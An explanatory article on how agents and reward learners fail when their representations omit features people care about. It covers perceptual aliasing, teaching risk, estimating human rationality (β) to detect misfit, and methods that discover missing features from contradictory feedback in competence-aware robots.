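# Discovering State Features an Agent's Representation Is Missing

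## What it means for an agent to be unable to tell two situations apart

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a game-playing program. It bases its choices on a description of its situation, which may be a short list of measurements picked by an engineer or the internal output of a neural network. Every such description leaves things out. Most omissions are harmless, and many help because an agent can learn faster from a shorter description. But when the description omits something that people's judgments depend on, two situations that a person would treat differently get the same description, so the agent can't tell them apart and has to treat them alike. Research on missing state features studies how to notice such an omission, find where it matters and get a person to supply what is missing.

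Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this problem perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Their program learned to move blocks while registering the details of only two marked objects at a time, so different arrangements of blocks could produce the same 20-bit input. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gave a plainer example in which a robot can see only forward, but whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it.

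### Representations and aliased states

A state is a complete real situation, and a feature is a measurable aspect of it, such as the distance to a laptop. The agent's representation is a map φ from each state s to a list of feature values φ(s). Two states s and s′ are aliased when φ(s) = φ(s′). Any rule the agent follows takes φ(s) as its input, so it must return the same action in both states, or the same probabilities over actions if the rule involves chance. Any score computed from φ must also be equal in both states.

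Aliasing two states s and s′ matters only when people want different actions in them or assign them different rewards. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) gives an exact test for a single decision. States that share a description form a cell, and the representation is adequate for the task exactly when each cell has an action that is best for every state in it that can occur. Adequacy therefore depends on the task and on which states can occur. How often those states occur affects only the size of the loss when the representation is inadequate. In tasks with many steps, a difference in reward can matter even where the best immediate action is the same, because the agent also has to decide which states to head for.

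A missing feature is an aspect that people's judgments depend on and that nobody could compute from φ(s), however cleverly they processed it.

### Why more data does not help

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driving agent that learns in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. Its representation has no place for them. On a real road, a street with an ambulance close behind and the same street without one produce the same description, and the agent confidently keeps driving. (They call such a description a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real state behind it.)

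To illustrate the harm, suppose 1% of the states that look the same to the agent contain an ambulance. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for driving on when there is an ambulance and a penalty of 2 for pulling over when there isn't.

| Behaviour | Cost with an ambulance (1%) | Cost without one (99%) | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always pull over | 0 | 2 | 1.98 |
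| Pull over only for ambulances | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only an agent that has the feature can follow the last row. Without it, the best policy is to drive on every time, at an average cost of 1.00. Choosing randomly between the two actions does not help, because any mixture has an average cost between 1.00 and 1.98. Huang proves more generally that randomising within a cell never beats the best single action. Further training would not help either, because a million more encounters would only make the agent's estimate of the 1% more precise, and it would still block every ambulance it met.

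The average loss depends on how often ambulances appear in the look-alike states. If they appeared in more than about 1.96% of them, the best single action would be to pull over, and the agent would then stop for no reason almost all the time. The average loss is highest at that threshold, where neither action is clearly better. Below it, the average loss is smaller, but each error is a failure to pull over for an ambulance, which is the more serious mistake. A low average loss is therefore poor evidence that the representation isn't missing anything important.

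The same limit applies to copying an expert. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) studies a common arrangement in robotics, in which a teacher program with full information learns a task and a student program with only a camera or a few sensors learns to imitate it. If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student's imitation error cannot reach zero if those states ever occur. The student may even do worse than the best policy its sensors allow. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student starts in the middle and can see only a short way. The sensible plan is to pick a direction and keep walking. A student that imitates a teacher who knows where the goal is instead learns to step left or right with equal probability until it can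 see an end.

Merging states can also keep trial-and-error learning from settling on a policy. Whitehead and Ballard set up a line of states leading to a goal and merged the third with the sixth, which is much closer to the goal. The learner gave the merged state an average of the two values. This overstated the value of the third state, so the learner began stepping back to it from the fourth. Even when the program started on the optimal policy, it moved away from it and then kept switching policies.

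Memory can help an agent tell some of these situations apart. Chrisman added a predictive model that keeps track of things not currently visible, so a robot that passed the charger earlier can take it into account after turning away. This works when some earlier observation differed between the two situations, so it doesn't help a driving agent whose description never registers ambulances or anything that goes with them.

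### Learning rewards from people's choices

In the driving example the costs were given. Often nobody can write them down, and the agent has to infer what a person wants from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. This is reward learning. Its output is a reward function, which scores behaviour, and in the simplest common form the score of a state is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

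A trajectory is a sequence of states, and its score is the sum of its states' scores. The features are fixed beforehand, and the agent learns the weights w.

To learn from human behaviour, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this model covers many kinds of input. Someone comparing two trajectories chooses between two options, while someone giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among all the trajectories they could have shown. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one trajectory scores 1 point more than another, the person picks at random when β = 0, picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time when β =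 5. The agent starts with a belief about which reward weights are plausible and, after each choice, uses Bayes' rule to shift that belief towards weights that made the choice likely.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the model is not the only plausible account of noisy choice and calls for richer models of human limitations. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the model is still the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's preferences, and developers there usually treat β as a fixed number for overall noisiness.

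An agent with no feature for laptops cannot learn from a person's choice between two ways of carrying a cup of coffee that differ only in how close they pass to a laptop. Both trajectories get the same score under all possible weights w, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half. Because the person's answer is equally likely under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged, no matter how many such answers it receives. If the trajectories also differ in something the agent does represent, such as the height of the cup, the result is worse, because the agent attributes the choice to height and learns a preference the person does not have.

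Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not change this if the network receives the same features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) states that the choice of features limits which rewards an agent can learn, however expressive the function applied to them.

### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) quantifies how much an agent's inability to tell situations apart can matter when the reward is linear in the features. Let x(s) be the full list of features the true reward depends on, and let w* be the true weights, scaled to length 1. The learner receives only φ(s) = A x(s), where A is a matrix that may drop some features or blend several into one. If A v = 0 for some direction v, the learner cannot detect a change in x(s) along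 v. The teaching risk ρ measures how much of what people care about lies in such directions. It is the largest value of w* · v over all vectors v of length 1 with A v = 0.

If two features have true weights (0.6, 0.8) and a learner receives only the first, the invisible direction is (0, 1) and the teaching risk is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The risk would be 0.6 if the learner received only the second feature, and zero if it received both.

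The risk enters a bound on performance. Each policy produces a list of expected feature totals, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the learner copies the teacher so well that, in the features it receives, their totals differ by less than ε. Then the difference in true reward between the two policies is less than

ε / σ + ρ × D.

Here D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ measures how much A shrinks the directions it preserves (in the example σ = 1). Better demonstrations and more practice push ε towards zero but don't affect the second term, which only a change to A can reduce. If D is 5, a learner with a risk of 0.8 could match the teacher perfectly in everything it perceives, and the bound would still allow a shortfall of up to 4. Changing A could mean adding a sensor to a car or telling a human learner that some overlooked quantity matters.

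Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. It therefore cannot distinguish an expert who walks to the right end and stays near it from one who does the same at the left end. The teacher gets a better worst-case result by demonstrating an inferior policy that stays around the middle, because the mirror image of that policy earns more reward than going to the left end.

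The bound is loose. In experiments on simulated grids with 100 features, learners often did well despite a fairly high risk, though their results varied less as the risk fell. Computing ρ also requires the true weights, so a teacher who knows them can use it, but the agent can't use it to find gaps in its own representation.

The paper shows that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward it can express, so a person doing everything right appears to be making mistakes. This result relies on a technical assumption about the range of possible policies.

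### Five causes of apparent disagreement

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) gives an everyday example. A robot asks a person for permission to open doors, and the person says yes for push doors and no for pull doors. The robot cannot tell the two kinds apart, so the person's consistent answers look random to it. Answers can also look random or wrong for other reasons, which need different remedies.

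The agent may not sense the feature at all. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects shape but not colour, and no processing of its output can recover the colour. The direct remedy is a new sensor. Where that is impractical, Ramakrishnan and colleagues have the agent learn where it is likely to be wrong and call for help there. They consider this safer than revising its policy over states it cannot tell apart. Mammadov and colleagues instead train the teacher to rely only on information the student can also recover, so that the student can copy it, though the student still cannot sense the missing feature.

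An agent may also be able to sense a feature but not use it in its decisions. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), a robot gets 50% approvals and 50% refusals at closed doors. When it takes door size into account, it finds that light doors are always approved and heavy ones always refused. The robot therefore needs to start using a feature it already has. If the raw measurements contain the information but no existing feature extracts it, as with the distance to a laptop in the work of Bobu and colleagues, a person can teach the feature by example.

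An agent may already use a feature even though the human data do not reveal its importance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the person does not care about the laptop or was just busy with the cup. The remedy for such an underspecified feature is to name it and ask for demonstrations that attend to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, the robot offers a choice between two trajectories that differ in that feature. Both methods assume that the list of candidate features already contains the right one, so neither would find a missing feature.

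Biased training data can cause errors that look much like those caused by a missing feature. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, imagine an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white or brown cats. It confidently labels a white dog a cat, even though its features include nose shape and whiskers. Colour alone separated the training examples, so the classifier could fit them without using the other features. Here, new data do help if they include white dogs, but more black dogs would change nothing. The remedy is to find which kinds of input the training data left out and retrain on examples of them.

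Finally, the person may be noisy. People slip, tire and find a robot arm awkward to steer. The right response is a lower β and more input of the same kind, since random errors average out. Showing the person the same real situation several times can help to separate noise from a missing feature. Their answers will vary if they are noisy but stay the same if they are responding to a feature the agent lacks. The agent cannot run this test from its own records, because different situations may look identical in its representation, so somebody has to replay a recording or restage the scene.

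Without such a check, the two are easy to confuse. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β from the person's input and treat a low value as a sign that none of its candidate rewards fits. They concede that a robot can sometimes explain the input fairly well with the wrong features and attribute the rest to slight human noise. This will happen more often as the set of candidate rewards gets richer, and the robot may need much more input before no single candidate can explain everything the person has done.

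## Testing whether any reward the agent can express explains a person's input

Bayes' rule compares an agent's candidate rewards only with one another, and their probabilities always add up to 1. If every candidate explains a person's behaviour badly, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the probability. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simulated robot arm that helps its operator by guessing which of two known goals they are steering towards. When the arm was moved along the best path to a third goal not on its list, the probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that set its share of control by that probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong goal.

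To notice a missing feature, the agent has to check whether the person's behaviour makes sense under any reward it can express. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice between three actions with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights on the two features have a positive sum, the first is best if the sum is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a person who orders it is either making a mistake or responding to something the two features don't capture.

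Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. They consider a robot that picks whichever weights make the person's orders most probable, and prove that it will follow a first order whenever some weights make that order best. If such a robot is about to disobey a first order, it probably lacks a feature. A robot with missing features obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that follows every order.

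### Situational confidence

People never steer a robot arm perfectly, so an all-or-nothing test would raise the alarm constantly. Bobu and colleagues instead use β, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model, to measure how well the best available reward explains the input. They infer it along with the reward weights, which they write θ. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and, after each input u, updates it in proportion to how probable that input was:

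b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

If some θ explains the input well, the belief concentrates on that θ and a high β. If none does, a high β makes the input very improbable under every θ, so the belief shifts to low values of β. For example, θ = (0.6, 0.8) gives the three actions above scores of −1.4, 0 and 1.4. The model then gives the middle action a probability of one third when β = 0, about 19% when β = 1 and less than 2% when β = 3. The middle action's probability also falls as β rises under any other weights, except those that give all three actions the same score, where β makes no difference.

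Only the product of β and θ affects the model's predictions, so θ = (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5 is indistinguishable from θ = (3, 4) with β = 1. A robot could therefore make β arbitrarily large by shrinking θ. Bobu and colleagues prevent this by giving every θ a length of 1, which makes the values of β comparable across hypotheses. However, β then also depends on how strongly the person cares, so a careful person with a mild preference can look the same as a careless person with a strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly notes that nobody can identify β from choices without a calibration reward, a case where the true reward is already known.

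The robot raises a flag when, for every θ, the most probable value of β is below a threshold ε. Bobu explains in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* that if a person seems suboptimal under all hypotheses, the representation is probably wrong.

For full demonstrations, the team computed the belief on a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The model also has to compare each demonstration with every trajectory the person could have chosen instead. There are too many to list, so the team used a sample of 1,500, each optimised for randomly chosen weights. They say this sampling method has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

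### Estimating β from a single push

Physical corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is still carrying out the task. Suppose a person pushes the arm and u is the list of torques this produces at its joints. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wants. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person trades off the quality of that path against their own effort, and so tends to keep this cost low:

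θ · Φ + λ‖u‖².

Here Φ is the list of feature totals along the bent path, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques, and λ sets how much effort matters. Cost is the negative of reward.

Inferring θ and β together would take too long, so they add an assumption. The person first decides what feature values they want, then chooses a push that produces them. The model now compares only pushes with the same Φ. The term θ · Φ is equal for all of them and cancels, which leaves effort as the only difference. Let u* be the smallest push that would change the known features equally. Approximating the cost by a quadratic curve around u* gives

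P(u | β) ≈ c × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and c does not depend on β. The logarithm of this probability is (k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to β is k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), which is zero when

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The bracket is the effort the person spent beyond what the known features required. For example, a robot arm might have seven joints (k = 7) and only one feature, distance to the table, with λ = 1 and a push of ‖u‖² = 10. If the person pushed almost straight down, the smallest push that brings the arm equally close to the table might have ‖u*‖² = 9. One unit of effort is then unexplained, and β = 7/2 = 3.5. If the person pushed mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have brought the arm equally close. With ‖u*‖² = 2, eight units are unexplained and β = 7/16, or about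 0.44. The extra effort may have gone into something the robot doesn't represent.

Zurek and colleagues derive a similar formula for someone steering an arm continuously. They replace wasted effort with the extra cost of the person's path over the best path to a goal. They also multiply k by the number of time steps so far, because a longer movement gives the person more chances to make small errors.

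### Turning β into a smaller update

A β of 0.44 has no fixed meaning, so Bobu and colleagues calibrated β against examples. They had told participants which feature to correct, so they knew whether the robot had that feature for each push. They fitted one chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the β values of explained pushes and another to those of unexplained pushes. They fitted a separate pair of distributions for each feature because people often changed more than one feature by accident.

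When a new push arrives, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at the push's β. Suppose values near 0.44 are four times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot's features explain this push is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

An ordinary learner would move its weights by a step size α times the change in features that the push caused. The new rule multiplies that step by a fraction g:

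θ_new = θ_old − α × g × (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned).

To compute g, the robot compares two explanations of the push. In the first, the person wanted a change that θ can express. In the second, the change in the known features was random variation around the planned path. Each explanation gets a score proportional to the product of its probability given β and how well it predicts the change in features, and g is the first score divided by the sum of the two. The robot makes the full update if it is certain that its features explain the push, and no update if it is certain that they don't. If g is 0.2, a push that would have changed a weight by 0.5 changes it by only 0.1.

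### Ignoring the input, asking, or updating cautiously

Shrinking the update is one response to low confidence. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while a robot that gets only occasional corrections could discard those it can't explain and carry on. Discarding a correction keeps the robot from learning something false, but it also loses evidence that a feature is missing and leaves the person's problem unsolved.

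*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) recommends that a robot with low confidence in its interpretation ask for explicit confirmation when a mistake would be severe. If a mistake would be minor, the robot may act without asking and occasionally be wrong, provided the person can interrupt it.

Zurek and colleagues' robot hands back control by giving the person a share of 1/β, capped at 1, so the person has full control when β is 1 or less and a quarter of it when β is 4. If β falls below a threshold for every known goal or skill, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new goal or skill. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses a similar threshold to decide when a person should teach the robot a new feature.

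Independent results support erring towards a low β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the robot's assumed β rises. A low β is still a good choice when the person is optimal. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it in simulated grids. According to that paper, most Bayesian methods for inferring rewards still require designers to set β by hand.

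### Experiments with people

Bobu and colleagues first tested demonstrations, in which 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop, so the most probable β for all 12 together was about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, β stayed low under every θ.

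Two other set-ups misled the robot. With a different starting position, some people who were protecting their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low again when it used all 12 demonstrations together. An agent can therefore fail to notice a missing feature as long as a known feature varies with it.

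The opposite error appeared when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. By the robot's definition, the best path lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration looked noisy and was not enough to identify the right weights, although all 12 together were.

To test corrections, another 12 people pushed the arm once while it followed a fixed path. The researchers then recalculated β as if the robot had different subsets of features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. Explained pushes had significantly higher β (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The β values for unexplained pushes clustered near zero, but those for explained pushes covered a wide range. A difference in averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge an individual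 push. Unexplained pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from all of them would infer preferences nobody had.

The main user study compared a robot that used a fixed β with one that estimated β. Twelve participants aged 18 to 30, ten with a technical background, each used both robots in random order. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty movement and the desired one, practised once, and completed two recorded rounds.

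The researchers measured regret, the gap in feature values between the desired movement and the actual one. They also measured the length of the path the robot's weights took during learning, since a long path suggests that the robot kept revising them.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
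| Distance travelled by the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (F(1, 7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). With those degrees of freedom the p-value should be about 0.02, so one of the reported figures is probably wrong, but the difference would be significant either way. Participants did not rate the two robots significantly differently on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense because estimating β stops the robot from drawing false conclusions but does not teach it the missing feature. The study had only 12 participants, so it also cannot establish that estimating β has no drawbacks when the robot's features are adequate.

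### What a low β can mean

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the ambiguity. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard analysis implies that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. An equally good explanation of the data is that the doctors are right and the records lack something they could see, so the analyst has to decide whether to trust the records or the doctors.

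*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets the rationality parameter β vary between comparisons and gives less weight to feedback that is likely to be unreliable. If people gave some of that feedback because of a feature the reward model lacks, giving it less weight would suppress the evidence needed to find that feature.

Benac and colleagues assume the experts chose their actions well. Their method first learns the best single reward from the recorded data and holds it fixed. It then looks for the smallest adjustments to that reward that make the expert's actions look optimal. The adjustments are separate for each trajectory and confined to small regions of the recorded states. Their size estimates how much information is missing, and their location shows where the missing information matters.

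In a simulated navigation task with one hidden left-or-right choice, the standard method predicted actions almost perfectly except around the fork, where its accuracy was 67.9%. The adjustments were concentrated there. Their average size was 1.2 with one hidden choice, 2.7 with two independent hidden choices, and 1.1 when two forks depended on the same hidden choice. The average size therefore reflected the amount of missing information rather than the number of forks.

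They then applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The average size of the adjustments was 13.66 when time was the only recorded feature, 13.56 after adding features that predict little, and 5.63 with all 14 clinical variables. Even with all 14, the adjustments raised accuracy in predicting actions from 63% to 89%. This gain is weaker evidence of missing information than the adjustments' sizes, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions it then predicts. The method would also count a tired doctor's mistakes as missing information, and it cannot identify what is missing.

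A third possibility is that the Boltzmann model describes the person badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. Merker and colleagues make the model more flexible by giving each feature its own β.

The threshold ε is also hard to set because the scale of β depends on the units of the features. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres makes every feature value 100 times larger and β 100 times smaller. Bobu and colleagues recommend setting ε with a few simulated trajectories. For corrections, the value of λ doesn't matter as long as it is the same during calibration and use. But if the assumed spread of unexplained changes is far too wide or too narrow, the robot treats every push as explained. The researchers could not automate this calibration. It also requires examples of unexplained pushes, which they collected by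 choosing features to withhold from the robot. A feature no designer has thought of may produce a different range of β.

### Why misfit may show only across many inputs

The richer the agent's set of rewards, the less a single input can reveal, and with a rich enough set the test can fail completely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under the maximum-entropy model, a version of the Boltzmann model for sequences of actions, some reward explains any policy that gives every action a non-zero probability. Suppose the robot that can't tell push doors from pull doors gets permission to open half of them. A reward that scores opening and waiting equally predicts this record perfectly. The robot would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care whether it opens a door or waits, because it can't see the feature they care about.

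Other tests look for contradictions across a set of choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tests whether any utility function could explain a series of choices made under changing constraints, and limits how often noise alone causes a false alarm. Its main example is an enemy radar whose settings observers can measure only imprecisely.

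Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a test for pairwise comparisons. If a single score for each option explains people's choices, the log-odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C must add up to the log-odds of choosing A over C. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each has log-odds of about 1, so people should choose A over C with log-odds of about 2, or about 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even though the results consistently rank A above B and B above C.

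Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, and its cause is unclear. People may notice some differences between answers more easily than others. The votes also come from many users and many kinds of question, and pooling them can create the same pattern. Xing proves that the votes alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. An even split may therefore mean that people are indifferent, or that they missed an important difference.

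The agent may not need many inputs if the person can say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that passes a spoken correction, such as a request not to spill coffee on the laptop, to a language model along with its current list of features. The language model outputs yes or no to whether those features capture the correction and, if they don't, proposes a new one. This check uses the meaning of the correction instead of β, so a clumsy movement can't be mistaken for a sign of a missing feature. It requires the person to notice the problem and put it into words, and the language model to interpret those words correctly. The paper also points out that a representation can be wrong because it includes irrelevant features or defines a feature too narrowly, for example by tracking laptops when the person cares about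 all electronics. An irrelevant feature would not produce a low β, since adding features can only make a person's behaviour easier to explain.

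## Using contradictory feedback to find an unused feature

Basich and colleagues assume that people give the same answer whenever the same situation recurs. If a person lets a robot open only half the doors it asks about, the robot therefore attributes the mixed answers to a difference between the doors that its representation leaves out, not to the person's indifference. It then searches its unused measurements for one that separates the approvals from the refusals.

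### Competence-aware systems

The method builds on a planning model from *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. At each step of a task, a competence-aware system chooses both an action and how much a person should be involved in it. The usual version has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What happens | Feedback the robot can get |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person does it | None |
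| Verified | The robot asks permission first | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The robot acts while the person watches | Override or no signal |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

The robot learns a predictor λ from past feedback. λ(σ | s, a) is the probability that the person gives signal σ when the robot attempts action a in state s. The robot plans with these probabilities, weighing the cost of the task against the cost of the person's time. Its competence for an action is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest cost if it knew the person's true probabilities. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the robot, and a person who underrates the robot lowers its competence. The robot is level-optimal in a state if the level it picks there matches its competence.

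A robot can learn these probabilities accurately and still bother people too much, because 50% may be the best prediction its features allow. Using every available feature from the start would multiply the number of states it has to plan over. For example, three door sizes and two opening mechanisms would turn one closed-door state into six. The robot therefore starts with a few active features and activates another only when the feedback gives it a reason to.

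### Finding the state and the feature

Basich and colleagues call feedback ε-consistent if the person gives the same signal for the same state and action with probability at least 1 − ε. A state is indiscriminate if, for at least one action, the robot cannot predict any signal with enough confidence:

λ(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ for every signal σ.

The designer must choose a δ between ε and 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of possible signals. The lower limit keeps ordinary noise from triggering a search. The upper limit is needed because the most likely signal always has a probability of at least 1/n, so a larger δ would never flag anything.

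A discriminator is an inactive feature, or a set of them, that improves the predictor's accuracy by at least α when the robot adds it. The search has five steps:

1. The robot picks an indiscriminate state in which it has tried the action in question at least m times. If there is none, it stops.
2. It splits all its recorded feedback into a training set and a validation set.
3. Using the training records for that state and action, it measures how strongly each inactive feature correlates with each signal.
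4. It retrains the predictor with each of the k best candidates added.
5. It keeps the best candidate if validation accuracy rises by at least α, and then replans.

The person does no extra work, because the robot reuses answers it already has. The robot also doesn't have to revise its model of how its actions affect the world. Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the person lets the robot act, and that the person will stop the robot from trying anything it can't do.

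Suppose a robot has asked to open closed doors 30 times and received 15 approvals and 15 refusals. Neither answer has a predicted probability above 50%, so the state is indiscriminate for any δ up to 0.5. Noise does not plausibly explain this split. If the person answered wrongly 5% of the time, 30 answers would include one or two wrong ones on average, and the chance of exactly 15 would be about two in a trillion.

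The robot now compares the inactive features. If all 15 approvals were for light doors and all 15 refusals for heavy ones, door size has a correlation of 1 with approval. If 12 of the light doors and 3 of the heavy ones were blue, colour has a correlation of 0.6. The robot tries size first, which raises its accuracy on these doors from 50% to 100%. It then splits the closed-door state in two, so it can plan to go through light doors and avoid heavy ones.

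Ranking features one at a time can fail when they matter only in combination. Suppose the person approves red doors in the morning and blue doors in the afternoon. If the agent visits doors of each colour equally often at each time of day, neither colour nor time correlates with approval, although together they determine it. A later version of the method searches pairs and larger sets of features if no single feature works, but the number of sets grows quickly.

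### The campus experiment

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus. At first the robot represented obstacles only by the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling, and answered at random 5% of the time. The researchers included decoy features to make the search harder. Door colour matched door size perfectly in one building, and whether a street was one-way matched visibility with one exception. The robot needed m = 30 visits before it could flag a state, and it tried only the top candidate each time (k = 1).

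When every delivery had a random start and destination, the robot added the features the person used and none of the decoys. It became level-optimal in nearly 100% of states. A standard competence-aware system, which could not add features, improved by only a few percent.

On a fixed route, the robot passed only one crosswalk and never found the visibility feature. Visibility at a given crosswalk did not change, so it could not explain any variation in the answers there. The robot could manage that crosswalk without the feature, but it would have been unprepared for one with a blind corner. For the same reason, a robot that worked only in the building where colour matched size could not have learned which of the two mattered. The search depends on varied experience as well as on the number of visits. Even so, the standard system did much worse on the fixed route: it was level-optimal in less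 than 40% of the states it visited, over 40 percentage points behind, despite receiving more than 100 extra feedback signals.

The reported setting of δ = 0.95 cannot be right, because the paper's own definition limits δ to less than 0.75 when there are four signals. A value of 0.95 would mean flagging a state only if each signal had a probability of 5% or less, which is impossible because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. The simulated robot did add features, so the code must have used some other threshold. The researchers may have meant a required confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to δ = 0.05.

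### Later versions

The 2021 version, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues), repeats the value of 0.95 for δ but redefines ε as the probability of a consistent answer instead of the probability of noise. Its simulated person has ε = 0.95, so δ must be strictly between 0.05 and 0.75, which excludes 0.05, the value probably intended. The journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), gives the permitted range but no value for its experiments, so anyone reproducing the results has to choose δ themselves.

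The 2021 version replaces the fixed minimum of 30 visits with a calculation like the one for the doors above. For each signal, the robot works out how probable its records would be if that signal were always the correct answer. It flags the state only if this probability is very low for every signal. The robot can therefore act on a few glaring contradictions before it reaches 30 visits.

In the new campus simulation, the person also considered how many pedestrians were about, which the robot could not measure. Over 200 deliveries, the robot added the three features from the first experiment and the time of day, which served as a proxy for pedestrian traffic. It became level-optimal in roughly 100% of all states, but it started at about 93% because most states contain no obstacle. It reached over 90% in the states it visited, which is a more informative result. Basich and colleagues acknowledged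 in 2020 that proxies may cause errors where the correlation breaks down. For example, a robot that learned that noon is busy would be wrong on a public holiday.

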